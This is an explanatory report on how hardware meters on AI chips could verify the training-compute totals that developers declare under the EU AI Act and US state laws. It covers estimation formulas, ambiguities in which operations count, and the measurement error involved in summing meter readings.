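# Verifying declared AI training compute with hardware meters

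## Declared training compute and how it is checked today

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic computers do to produce an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Legislators in the European Union and several US states use it to decide which models and developers their rules for the most advanced AI cover. When the arithmetic behind a model passes a set total, its developer takes on duties such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. At present the developer calculates that total itself, and authorities have little beyond the developer's own records to check it against. Hardware meters in or beside the chips would instead count the arithmetic as it happens, and an inspector could certify the total, much as inspectors certify a quantity of fuel or electricity from a meter.

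### Training runs, chips and operations

The AI models these laws cover are very large collections of adjustable numbers called parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta, has 405 billion of them. A training run sets their values. The developer passes examples through the model, which for a language model are pieces of text called tokens. Software compares the model's predictions with the real text, works backwards to find how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts the parameters slightly. It repeats this batch by batch over trillions of tokens. The longest and most expensive run, pre-training, comes first. Shorter runs usually follow, such as fine-tuning on examples of good answers.

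Nearly all of this computation is multiplication and addition. One addition or multiplication of numbers in the computer's floating-point format is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The laws set limits on total FLOP, while chip datasheets give a chip's speed in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. The two abbreviations are easy to confuse, but they differ in the same way as litres and litres per minute.

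AI training runs on accelerators, chips that perform huge numbers of arithmetic operations in parallel. The best known are data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs). An Nvidia H100 can in theory reach about 10^15 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) in the 16-bit number format common in training, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, and xAI was running 100,000 in a single cluster by July 2024. Frontier training runs usually last two to four months.

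Regulators can use operation counts because language models predict text better as developers use more compute for pre-training, and the improvement is smooth enough to extrapolate. Researchers call these empirical relationships scaling laws. Erben and colleagues add that a company can estimate the total operation count before training begins, long before anyone could test the finished model. They also note that the total tracks cost, so a high threshold spares small developers.

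The European Commission itself calls training compute an "imperfect" proxy for capability. Algorithms improve, so the same capability needs less compute each year. Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that smaller models often beat larger ones and that the link between compute and capability was becoming less predictable. Erben and colleagues estimate that one round of preference tuning (training on pairs of better and worse answers) for a 405-billion-parameter model in the Tülu family took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP. That is roughly five orders of magnitude less than the underlying model's training compute, yet they warn that such techniques can markedly strengthen particular capabilities. They propose using the compute threshold only to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models for closer scrutiny, and relying on other legal routes to catch the exceptions. Even this limited use would require trustworthy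 compute figures.

### Thresholds and reporting duties

The EU AI Act's main threshold is 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute, which includes all the operations that the rule assigns to making one model, from pre-training through later fine-tuning. Above this threshold, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider may argue against the presumption. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate the model, mitigate risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

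The provider, usually the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market under its own name, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 threshold or learning that it will. Those two weeks can start before training does. Companies allocate chips well ahead of a large run, so the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call for an estimate of training compute before pre-training starts. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must still track the compute it actually uses, in case later work pushes the model's total above it.

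Providers have to submit little evidence with the notice. Under the guidelines, they give the estimate to two significant figures and describe how they reached it, including any approximations. The guidelines allow an error of 30 per cent. Separately, providers must keep technical documentation of the computing resources, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The guidelines do not list chip logs or instrument readings among the items to submit.

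The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It says it can demand information, evaluate a model, require measures up to recall from the market, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can still classify the model as a systemic-risk model and fine the provider. For models already on the market before August 2025, the Commission's public answers on the guidelines give providers until 2 August 2027 to comply. An official who doubts a declared figure can now demand the calculations behind it, but those calculations still come from the provider's own documents.

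American state law requires less. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained using more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past that threshold. When it deploys a frontier model, it must publish a transparency report giving its website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of their risk assessments. The report does not have to state the compute total, so a developer declares only implicitly, by publishing or not publishing a report, whether its model exceeded 10^26 operations.

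New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10^26 figure. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives its effective date as 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that California, New York and now Illinois share a template of definitions and thresholds. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists the contents of New York's transparency report, which match California's basic list and also include no compute figure. Large developers in New York must also file a disclosure statement, but Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act enters into force* lists its contents as identity, ownership and points of contact.

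Illinois has gone further with the first US law to require yearly independent compliance audits of large frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and the audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). But the audits cover model risks and mitigations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A federal bill of July 2026 has a similar scope. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026) defines an assessment as a review of a developer's safety framework, governance, risk monitoring and mitigation.

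According to these summaries, no audit law yet requires anyone to check the compute figure itself. An auditor in Illinois might still ask how a developer classified its models, but it is unclear from the summaries whether the audit would cover this. The audit applies only to developers that already count themselves above the 10^26 threshold, so a company that understated its total to stay below it would not be audited.

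From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, and the law directs it to favour ones that are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".

### Two ways to estimate the total

A developer can arrive at its declared total from the hardware or from the model. The hardware route starts from how fast a chip could work and scales down to what it achieved. If N chips run for L seconds, each with a theoretical peak of H operations per second, and they achieve a share U of that peak on average, then the total C is

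C = N × L × H × U

The share U, called the utilisation, never reaches 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or for earlier steps to finish. Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60 per cent as the usual range for language models. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period separately and adds the results.

The European Commission gives a worked example using an unnamed language model, Model H, whose published description reports 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s. GPU-hours already combine the number of chips with the time they ran.

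- 370,000 hours × 3,600 seconds = 1.33 × 10^9 chip-seconds
- at a peak of 989 TFLOP/s (9.89 × 10^14 operations per second), 1.32 × 10^24 FLOP if the chips had never paused
- at 50 per cent utilisation, 6.59 × 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission prints as 6.5 × 10^23

The peak comes from a datasheet and the hours from the developer, but the 50 per cent utilisation is an assumption. Using the usual extremes of 20 and 60 per cent instead gives estimates from 2.6 × 10^23 to 7.9 × 10^23, a threefold range. The estimate also has to use the peak for the number format used in the run, because the same chip typically works about twice as fast in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one.

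The second route ignores the hardware and counts what the model's mathematics requires. When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass costs about 2 operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out the corrections, costs about twice as much, or 4 per parameter. That makes 6 per parameter for every token. With P parameters and D tokens,

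C ≈ 6 × P × D

For Llama 3.1 405B, P is 405 billion and D is about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure that Erben and colleagues report. The shortcut leaves out the attention mechanism, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, which needs more compute as the text gets longer. A detailed count that includes attention comes to 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6 per cent higher. The gap is small because most of the training text came in stretches of about 8,000 tokens, and only about 5 per cent of the training used stretches of 131,000. By either count, the model is at about four times the European threshold and well under the American one.

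In a mixture-of-experts model, only some parameters are active for each token, so P should include only those. The formula counts model operations, which are the operations the mathematics requires. The number of executed operations, which are those the chips perform, can be higher, for example when software repeats a calculation to save memory.

Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware approach for regulation because it is simple, works for any training method and does not require a company to reveal its architecture or dataset size. They acknowledge that neither formula gives the true amount of compute. Driver settings, compilers and instruction sets all affect what the chips do, so a rule has to rely on an approximation.

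### Comparing the estimates

Because the formulas draw on different facts, each offers some check on the other. Erben and colleagues propose that regulators require both estimates from every provider and look for disagreement. Llama 3.1 405B shows how such a check might work. Its 16,384 chips had a combined peak of about 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s. To perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, they would need about 45 days at 60 per cent utilisation, 68 days at 40 per cent and 136 days at 20 per cent. A regulator could challenge a developer that claimed the same total from ten days on the same cluster, because the chips could not perform that many operations in ten days even at their peak rate. A claim of 60 days would be plausible, but the regulator would still have little evidence of whether the total was right to within a third.

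The method is about that coarse in practice. Across 23 models with both estimates, the study reports that the two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a wide spread. It also cites earlier work that found gaps of up to a factor of 2 between honest estimates. It suggests treating a discrepancy as evidence of non-compliance only when it is implausibly large, such as more than tenfold. That is a wide tolerance for enforcing a legal threshold. For a final figure, the study proposes the harmonic mean of the two estimates, which leans towards the lower one. If the hardware estimate is 1.4 × 10^25 and the architecture estimate is 7 × 10^24, the harmonic mean is 9.3 × 10^24, just under the European threshold, although the hardware estimate is well over it.

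Deliberate understatement is a harder problem than imprecision. Both formulas are simple products, so anyone who can edit the records can scale both results together. A developer whose run took 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP could halve the number of tokens in one document and the chip-hours in another. Both estimates would then fall by half and agree as closely as before. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparison "would not allow for detection of fraudulent reporting", since the regulator can only check the provider's disclosures against one another.

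The study lists other ways to make a false account harder to sustain. A regulator could infer chip-hours from energy use, though the provider also supplies the energy figure in the technical documentation. The regulator could also look for models that perform suspiciously well for their declared compute, ask cloud companies for usage data, or protect employees who speak up. None of these methods counts the operations. For direct verification, according to the study, the authority or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware. The study cites a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit for activity logs on the chips themselves, with regular inspection. Its assessment was that such a system could be highly effective against under-reporting if governments and chipmakers implemented it everywhere, but that in 2025 the technology was "not available yet".

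### The case for metering in six premises

If regulators had meters on the chips, they would add up the readings from all the chips over the whole period in question and compare this metered total with the declared total. The metered total could confirm the declared total only if six separate conditions were met.

1. Definition. The rule says exactly which operations count towards a model's total, so that two competent people would arrive at the same figure.
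2. Sensing. The meter responds to those operations, or to something that converts into them reliably, such as the electrical power a chip draws.
3. Summation. Errors stay within a known bound as the readings of thousands of chips add up over months.
4. Attribution. The operations in the count went into the declared model, and not into a different model or into answering customers' requests.
5. Completeness. No chip and no hour that contributed to the model is missing from the count.
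6. Integrity. Nobody has altered a reading between the sensor and the person who certifies the total.

If all six hold, the metered total equals the model's cumulative training compute to within the stated bound. Otherwise, the total is not the legally relevant quantity, even if the meters are accurate.

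## Which operations count towards the total

A meter can certify a declared total only if it counts the same operations that the law includes in that total. Under the European rules it does not, because the legal total leaves out some of the arithmetic that the developer's chips perform and includes some that may have been done years earlier in another company's data centre.

These differences mattered less when legislators drafted the EU AI Act. Pre-training, which everyone agrees counts, then accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, according to *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, an article from the research organisation Epoch AI. Developers have since put much more compute into the activities on which the rules differ most: generating training text with other models, distillation (training a model to imitate a stronger one) and reinforcement learning that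 improves reasoning. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of the compute for its R1 model on stages after pre-training.

### Model operations and executed operations

Chips often execute more than the 6 model operations per parameter per token given by the rule of thumb. A common reason is activation recomputation, a technique that saves memory.

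During the forward pass, each layer of the model produces intermediate results called activations. The backward pass uses them to work out the corrections, so the chips normally hold them all in memory until then. In a large model they take up too much room, so the software can discard most of them and recalculate them when the backward pass reaches each layer.

With full recomputation, the software keeps only the inputs to selected layers and runs the whole forward pass again, which doubles the time spent on forward passes (*Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training*, 2024). The second forward pass adds 2 operations per parameter per token, so the chips execute 8, one third more than the 6 that are mathematically required.

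Selective recomputation adds far less than one third to the number of operations. The software repeats only the steps whose results fill a lot of memory but take little arithmetic to reproduce. An appendix to *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) gives the ratio of executed to model operations as about 1 + s/6h, where s is the length of each stretch of text in tokens and h is the width of the model's layers. For s = 8,192 and h = 16,384, that is an extra 8 per cent. However, the separate operation counts in the same appendix add up to an overhead of s/18h, or about 3 per cent.

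Recomputation reproduces the same activations, so it does not make the finished model more capable. If two developers trained the same model on the same data, one could execute a third more operations than the other because its chips had less memory.

Each count has a corresponding measure of utilisation. Model FLOP utilisation divides model operations per second by the chip's theoretical peak, and hardware FLOP utilisation divides executed operations per second by the same peak. For example, a cluster running constantly at its theoretical peak could perform 1.92 × 10^25 operations during a run. If it executes 9.6 × 10^24, of which 7.2 × 10^24 are model operations, its hardware utilisation is 50 per cent and its model utilisation is 37.5 per cent.

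The European Commission's hardware formula uses the "average percentage of GPU utilisation" without specifying whether that includes recomputation. A provider that includes it enters 50 per cent and gets 9.6 × 10^24 operations, while one that excludes it enters 37.5 per cent and gets 7.2 × 10^24. Both follow the formula as written, but the lower percentage fits better with the rest of the guidelines, which let providers leave recomputation out.

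Erben and colleagues specify model FLOP utilisation, which settles the ambiguity but weakens their proposed cross-check between the hardware estimate and the architecture estimate. Developers calculate model utilisation from the number of tokens processed per second and the operations the model needs for each token. If they then multiply it by peak throughput and chip-hours, the peak cancels out and the result is 6 × P × D again, so the two estimates agree by construction. For an independent check, the regulator would need a count of executed operations, which a meter could supply.

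Chips commonly perform a multiplication and an addition as a single combined step, so the total depends on whether that step counts as one operation or two. Epoch AI counts it as two in its database of models, to match the way chipmakers report performance, and the rule of thumb of 6 operations per parameter uses the same convention. A meter that counted each combined step once would read half the expected total.

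### What the European Commission counts

Under the July 2025 guidelines, providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This broad principle comes from a recital (an explanatory passage at the front of the AI Act) that names pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. An annex to the guidelines covers particular activities.

Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated. If it is not publicly accessible, the provider must count the forward passes that produced it, including those for discarded samples. In the European Commission's example, a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. All 100 count, because the provider needed all of them to find the 10. An inspector could not check this from the finished dataset, which contains only the 10. A meter on the chips that generated the samples would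 have counted the operations for all 100, so on this point metering would give better evidence than the provider's formula.

Compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data need not count, since a provider may be unable to distinguish such data from other public text. A developer that generates a dataset privately could therefore apparently remove that compute from its total by publishing the dataset later, even though its chips performed the same operations.

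If a developer combines the parameters of several models, or starts training from an existing model's parameters, it must also count the compute used to train those models. If another company trained one of them, the developer's own meters would not have recorded that compute.

The annex also lists compute that providers need not include:

- evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses
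- exploratory research that improves the model only through what people learn from it
- failed experiments in generating synthetic data, if the developer discards the results
- training the teacher model used in distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning
- recomputation of activations to save memory

An engineer could recognise recomputation from the program that the chips ran, but the other exclusions on this list depend on why the developer ran the computation or what it did with the results. A forward pass involves the same kind of arithmetic whether the model is answering a test question or writing a training example. If the developer generates 100 samples, all 100 count if it keeps one, but none need count if it abandons the whole batch as a failed experiment. Nobody can know which applies while the chips are running,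 so a meter could not sort these operations as it counts them.

In distillation, the provider may leave the compute that trained the teacher model out of the total. But the teacher's later forward passes appear to fall under the synthetic data rule if they produce private training examples.

Under the guidelines, providers "need not" include the listed items, so a cautious provider that adds recomputation to its total has not clearly made a mistake. The guidelines are also non-binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. They contain two definitions of training compute. For a model without systemic risk, only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates counts. The wider cumulative total applies when a provider assesses whether its model has crossed the 10^25 threshold.

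### California's wording and the Joint Research Centre study

California's definition is much shorter. It includes only the training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. It does not mention synthetic data, evaluations, discarded experiments or recomputation. A developer could reasonably interpret "trained using" more than 10^26 operations as counting every operation the chips executed during the run, or only those the mathematics required. Generating text beforehand is harder to include, since it is neither a training run nor a modification of a model.

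Unlike the EU AI Act's threshold, the Californian definition includes integer operations. A meter that counted only floating-point operations would miss part of the Californian total if a developer trained in an integer format.

Erben and colleagues propose counting only computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

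Under this test, the operations used to generate training data count only in some cases. The study's clearest example is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, roughly 540 times the 10^11 needed to train on that move. The search counts because the resulting positions suited the program at that stage of its learning and would have been much less useful to another model. Generating general training text with a language model does not count, because a developer can store the text and use it to train any number of models.

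Erben and colleagues disagree most with the Commission about reusable synthetic data. The Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data whether or not another model could use the data, while Erben and colleagues would exclude it if the data is reusable. They argue that reusable synthetic text is much like text written by people, that an auditor would struggle to identify it in a dataset, and that a company that generates its own data should not face a higher total than one that buys it. They acknowledge that the recital favours counting this compute. Their auditing argument is strong for purchased data, because the buyer may not know how many samples the seller discarded, but weaker when a developer generates data on its own metered chips. Excluding that work would also let a developer use large amounts of compute to improve its training data without moving closer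 to the threshold.

Some forward passes count towards the total and others don't, even within one training method. In the preference tuning that Erben and colleagues analyse, several models answer a set of prompts and another model grades the answers. These forward passes don't count, because the answers and grades can be reused. The model being trained then runs forward passes to calculate how likely it would have been to give each selected answer. These do count, because the probabilities are useful only for that model.

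Combining models can produce an even larger gap. Suppose a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations, into one mixture-of-experts model. Erben and colleagues recommend using the largest single figure, so the starting total is 10^25. On a plain reading of the Commission's guidelines, the developer adds all ten figures and gets 10^26, assuming the models share no earlier training that it would count twice.

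The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, excludes recomputation from the total in its *Issue Brief* because repeating operations saves memory but adds nothing to the model's capability. It also excludes discarded branches of development, as do Erben and colleagues.

### Sparse models and number formats

If a mixture-of-experts model has 10^12 parameters but activates only 10^11 for each token, using the full number in the 6 × P × D formula gives a total ten times too high. A meter that counts executed operations would avoid this error, since the chips do no arithmetic for the inactive parameters. It would also give the correct total when a developer freezes some parameters while training others. Each frozen parameter requires 4 operations per token instead of 6, according to Erben and colleagues.

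A finer kind of sparsity makes counting harder. Some developers set half of a model's parameters to zero in a regular pattern, and certain chips can skip those zeros. Other chips multiply by them anyway and execute about twice as many operations in the affected layers. Erben and colleagues would count only the operations on non-zero parameters. To get that figure from a raw count, an inspector would need to know which parameters were zero and how the chip handled them.

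The European Commission counts every operation equally regardless of numerical precision, so an 8-bit multiplication counts the same as a 32-bit one. The Frontier Model Forum recommends the same rule and extends it to integer operations. Erben and colleagues justify the rule on the grounds that models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well in 16-bit and 32-bit formats.

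Applying the rule is harder if the meter estimates operations from how long a chip was busy. Suppose a chip spends half of its time on 16-bit arithmetic and half on 8-bit arithmetic, which runs twice as fast, at equal utilisation. Its average speed is 1.5 times the 16-bit speed. When mixed formats can't be separated, Erben and colleagues suggest using the peak speed for the smallest format. Here that would be twice the 16-bit speed, which would overstate the total by a third. They accept the overestimate as the cautious choice, but it could put a model that is just under the threshold over it.

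Counting all operations equally is harder to justify at very low precision. BitNet is a design for language models that replaces most multiplications with operations on one-bit numbers, which use far less energy. Erben and colleagues suggest that the coefficient in the formula might fall from 6 to as little as 0.16, but they derive that figure from BitNet's energy savings rather than from a count of its operations. Under a rule that ignores precision, an addition still counts as one operation, however little energy it uses. Using 0.16 would cut a total of 7.2 × 10^24 to about 1.9 × 10^23, and almost all of that reduction would come from measuring energy instead of counting operations.

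### One model, three totals

The rules can be compared on one hypothetical model with 10^11 parameters, which its developer trains on 1.2 × 10^13 tokens with full recomputation. Before training, the developer uses another model of the same size to generate 10^13 tokens of private synthetic text, keeps the best part for training and discards the rest.

Training requires 6 × 10^11 × 1.2 × 10^13 = 7.2 × 10^24 operations. Repeating the forward pass adds 2 × 10^11 × 1.2 × 10^13 = 2.4 × 10^24, so the chips execute 9.6 × 10^24 operations during training. Generating the synthetic text requires only forward passes, which take 2 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 2 × 10^24 operations.

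| Operations, in units of 10^24 | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Meter on all the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training passes | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Repeated forward passes | not counted | not counted | 2.4 |
| Private synthetic text | 2.0 | not counted | 2.0 |
| Total | 9.2 | 7.2 | 11.6 |

Under the Commission's rules the total is 9.2 × 10^24, below the threshold of 10^25, but the meter reads 11.6 × 10^24, which is above it. The meter is accurate, and the developer declared its total honestly.

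The gap is 26 per cent of the declared total, which is within the 30 per cent margin that the Commission allows for estimates. An official who compared the two figures would therefore have no evidence of a false declaration, even though only one of them triggers the duties for systemic-risk models.

If the developer had used selective recomputation, with an overhead of, say, 5 per cent, the meter would have read about 9.6 × 10^24, and both totals would have been below the threshold. If it had published the synthetic text, its legal total could have fallen to 7.2 × 10^24, while the meter reading stayed the same. For a project ten times as large in every part, the legal total would be 9.2 × 10^25 and the meter reading 1.16 × 10^26, so only the reading would exceed the Californian threshold. California's definition does not specify which of those two figures a developer should use.

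### Correcting the reading or changing the rule

An inspector could correct the reading using details that the developer declares. In the example, the inspector would subtract 2.4 × 10^24 for the repeated forward passes to get the legal total. Multiplying the whole reading by 6/8 would not work, because the reading also includes text generation, which did not use recomputation. The inspector would have to know how much of the reading came from each activity and what recomputation settings the developer used.

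Developers could also use these details to understate their compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.3 × 10^25 operations and no recomputation. If it falsely claims to have used full recomputation, the inspector reduces the reading by a quarter, to 9.75 × 10^24, and the model drops below the European threshold. The correction therefore requires the inspector to trust some of the developer's records, which the meter was supposed to make unnecessary.

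Inspectors could test such a claim by re-running part of the work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss partial re-runs of declared workloads in a data centre that both sides trust, though they call such shared infrastructure "a tall order". But they had rival governments in mind, and they also argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. A regulator with legal powers over a company is in an easier position. It could re-run a few randomly chosen training steps with the declared code and see whether the code repeats the forward pass. This would work for recomputation as long as the regulator could establish that the real run used the same code. It would help much less in deciding whether an abandoned batch of text was a failed experiment.

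Legislators or regulators could instead write the rule in terms of executed operations. Recomputation would then count without any correction. Erben and colleagues lend this approach some support by advising against excluding specific techniques, although their own test excludes reusable synthetic data. If several processes share a chip, hardware measurements cannot separate counted work from uncounted work, and the developer might have to run the processes on different machines, which would be somewhat slower.

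In Europe the change might not require new legislation. The Act refers to the "cumulative amount of computation used for training", and repeated forward passes fit that description. Only the Commission's guidelines exclude them, in a list that the Commission says may change as technology evolves.

The main objection to counting executed operations is that it would be unfair, because two identical models could have different legal totals if one developer could afford chips with more memory. A developer that used full recomputation would reach 10^25 executed operations after only 7.5 × 10^24 model operations. Regulators could raise the threshold by a third to compensate, but developers that did not use recomputation could then perform a third more model operations before the duties applied. Past estimates of training compute are also mostly in model operations, so regulators would find it harder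 to compare new models with old ones.

For recomputation alone, the executed count still seems the better basis for a metered rule. Full recomputation inflates the total by at most about a third, which is modest when the threshold is meant to separate models by order of magnitude, and the developer cannot lower its total by misdescribing its software settings. But changing the unit does not solve the problem of exclusions that depend on purpose, such as those for evaluations and failed experiments. Regulators would have to count these operations too or keep relying on the developer's account of them.

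Until the rules change, a raw reading could serve as an upper limit on the legal total. If the meters cover all the relevant chips, and the reading plus any outside compute, such as the training of merged models or the generation of purchased data, is below 10^25, the legal total must be below it too. A reading of 11.6 × 10^24 would give the regulator reason to ask the developer to explain the 1.6 × 10^24 operations above the threshold, but it would not show that the legal total had crossed it.

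## How a total is certified from measurements over time

A reading is useful, even as an upper limit, only if the inspector knows how far it could be from the true count. An error in one chip's reading may cancel out among thousands of others or carry through to the total, depending on its cause. Metrology, the science of measurement, has standard rules for telling these cases apart.

### Adding up a rate

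A chip performs operations at a rate r(t), in FLOP/s, that changes from moment to moment. Its total over a period is the integral of that rate, which is the area under a graph of rate against time. For a cluster, the integrals for all the chips add up:

C = Σᵢ ∫ rᵢ(t) dt

No instrument records a rate at every instant. The totaliser, the part of a meter that keeps the running total, therefore works with short intervals of length Δt. For each chip i and interval k, it multiplies the measured rate by the time and adds the result:

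C ≈ Σᵢ Σₖ rᵢₖ × Δt

The European Commission's hardware formula is a very coarse version of this sum. It treats a whole stretch of training as one interval in which every chip runs at the same average rate.

A chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s and a utilisation of 40 per cent performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second. A cluster of 10,000 such chips would perform 10^25 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With one reading per chip per second, the totaliser would have to add up 25 billion readings.

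### Counters and sampled readings

Some meters count every event, as a car's odometer counts the turns of a wheel. The inspector gets the total by subtracting the first reading from the last, however the rate varied in between. Other meters sample the rate, like a passenger who estimates the distance by glancing at the speedometer now and then. These meters don't record what happens between samples.

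Sampling is risky with training runs because the chips work in a repeating cycle. Suppose each training step takes exactly one second, with 0.4 seconds of arithmetic at full speed and 0.6 seconds of waiting for data from other chips. A sensor that samples once a second measures the same point in the cycle every time, so it will show either 100 per cent or zero utilisation for the whole run, when the true average is 40 per cent.

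Sampling at random moments removes this error. Each sample then has a 40 per cent chance of finding the chip busy, and after n samples the typical error in the chip's total, as a share of that total, is √(0.6 / (0.4n)), or 0.08 per cent for 2.5 million samples. Sampling all 10,000 chips at the same moments would barely reduce the error, because chips in one run are busy and idle at the same times. The moments also have to be unpredictable, or the developer could schedule pauses to coincide with them. A sensor that averages the rate over each interval, with no gaps, avoids the problem.

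Counters have a different weakness, which is that they start again at zero once they are full. A 64-bit counter holds about 1.8 × 10^19, so at 4 × 10^14 operations per second it fills in just under 13 hours. An inspector who read it once a day would miss 1.8 × 10^19 of the day's 3.5 × 10^19 operations, more than half, and the reading would look normal. The inspector can prevent this by reading the counter more often than it could fill at the chip's peak rate, here at least every five hours, or the designer can make the counter count in units of a million operations, so that it takes centuries to fill. A restart may also reset a counter, so the meter has to save the last value first.

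Clock error matters much less. A counter needs no clock to give a total. A sampling meter multiplies rates by times, so a fast clock inflates the total in the same proportion. But an ordinary quartz clock gains or loses only a few seconds a day, or about 0.005 per cent. Accurate clocks are more useful for showing that each record starts where the previous one ended.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

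The usual rules for measurement error come from the international Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). Its *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (JCGM, 2008) distinguishes random errors, which vary unpredictably from one reading to the next, from systematic errors, which do not average away. Taking more readings usually reduces the effect of random errors, but reducing a systematic error requires identifying its cause and correcting for it.

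The difference is enormous in a large cluster. Suppose each of n chips has a true total of x, and each meter has an independent random error with a standard deviation of u. The cluster's total is nx. Variances (the squares of standard deviations) add when errors are independent, so the variance of the total is nu² and its standard deviation is u√n. As a share of the total, the error is

u√n / nx = (u / x) / √n

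If the meters on 10,000 chips each have an independent error of 5 per cent, high and low readings mostly cancel, and the error in the total is smaller by a factor of √10,000, or 100, at 0.05 per cent. If every meter instead reads 5 per cent low for the same reason, such as a design fault, the total is also 5 per cent low, however many chips there are. On a total of 10^25 operations, the independent errors amount to about 5 × 10^21 and the shared error to 5 × 10^23.

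JCGM use ten electrical resistors of 1,000 ohms each to show how treating shared errors as independent understates the uncertainty of a total. A laboratory calibrates all ten against the same standard resistor, whose value is uncertain by 0.1 ohms, and then connects them in series. Assuming the ten errors are independent gives an uncertainty of 0.32 ohms for their total resistance. The correct figure is 1 ohm, because any error in the standard is present in all ten. Likewise, if a factory calibrates ten thousand chip meters against one reference chip, any error in the reference chip is present in all ten thousand.

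Real errors often fall between these extremes. Chips in one hall share a cooling system and a power supply, so their meters may drift together slightly. If the errors of each pair of meters have a correlation of just 0.01 (0 means independent and 1 means identical), the error in the total rises from 0.05 to 0.5 per cent. The accuracy of a cluster's total therefore depends mostly on the errors its meters share, and a more precise sensor on each chip would improve it little.

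### Calibration and drift

To find an error that all the meters share, an inspector calibrates them on a computation whose number of operations is known. For example, multiplying two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices takes about 2 × 10^12 operations by the ordinary method. If the meters show 1.9 × 10^12 on average, they read 5 per cent low, and the inspector can correct later readings by dividing them by 0.95.

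The inspector can test a random sample of chips instead of every chip. If individual meters differ by about 5 per cent, a sample of 100 chips gives the average error to within about 0.5 per cent (5 per cent divided by √100). Any uncertainty in the reference adds to this error. The correction assumes that the meters have the same percentage error in real training as in the test, which an inspector would have to check on actual GPUs.

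The JCGM advises against leaving a known error in place and quoting a wider margin to cover it. Under a law that sets a compute threshold, doing so would let a developer whose meters read 5 per cent low keep under-reporting its total by 5 per cent, and the wider margin would give the regulator a less decisive measurement.

Drift is a slow change in the meter's error. If a sensor is accurate on the first day and reads 2 per cent low on the last, with a steady change in between, the total for a steady workload is 1 per cent low. The total is further off if most of the work comes near the end. Calibrating before and after the run shows how much the error has changed, but leaves some doubt about how it changed in between.

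Drift also makes the readings from a long run less informative than the same number of independent readings. The √n formula holds only for independent errors, and JCGM warns that it may be unsuitable when errors are correlated in time. If a sensor's error typically persists for a day, a 29-day run with 2.5 million readings contains only about 29 independent errors.

### Missing records

A counter that keeps running while its log is down loses nothing, because the next reading includes the missing period. A sampling meter or a counter that resets loses that period. The inspector then cannot know what the chip did in that time, but can work out the most it could have done.

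Suppose 1 per cent of chip-hours are missing, and the chips averaged 40 per cent utilisation in the other 99 per cent. At worst, the chips ran at their full theoretical peak during the gap. The hidden operations, as a share of the metered total, then come to

0.01 × 100% / (0.99 × 40%) ≈ 2.5%

At 60 per cent utilisation, the top of the usual range, the gap could hide at most 1.7 per cent. At 20 per cent it could hide up to 5 per cent, so the same gap is more serious in an inefficient cluster. The formula should use the chip's peak speed for the fastest number format it supports. If an unrecorded process could have used 8-bit arithmetic at twice the 16-bit speed, the 2.5 per cent becomes 5 per cent.

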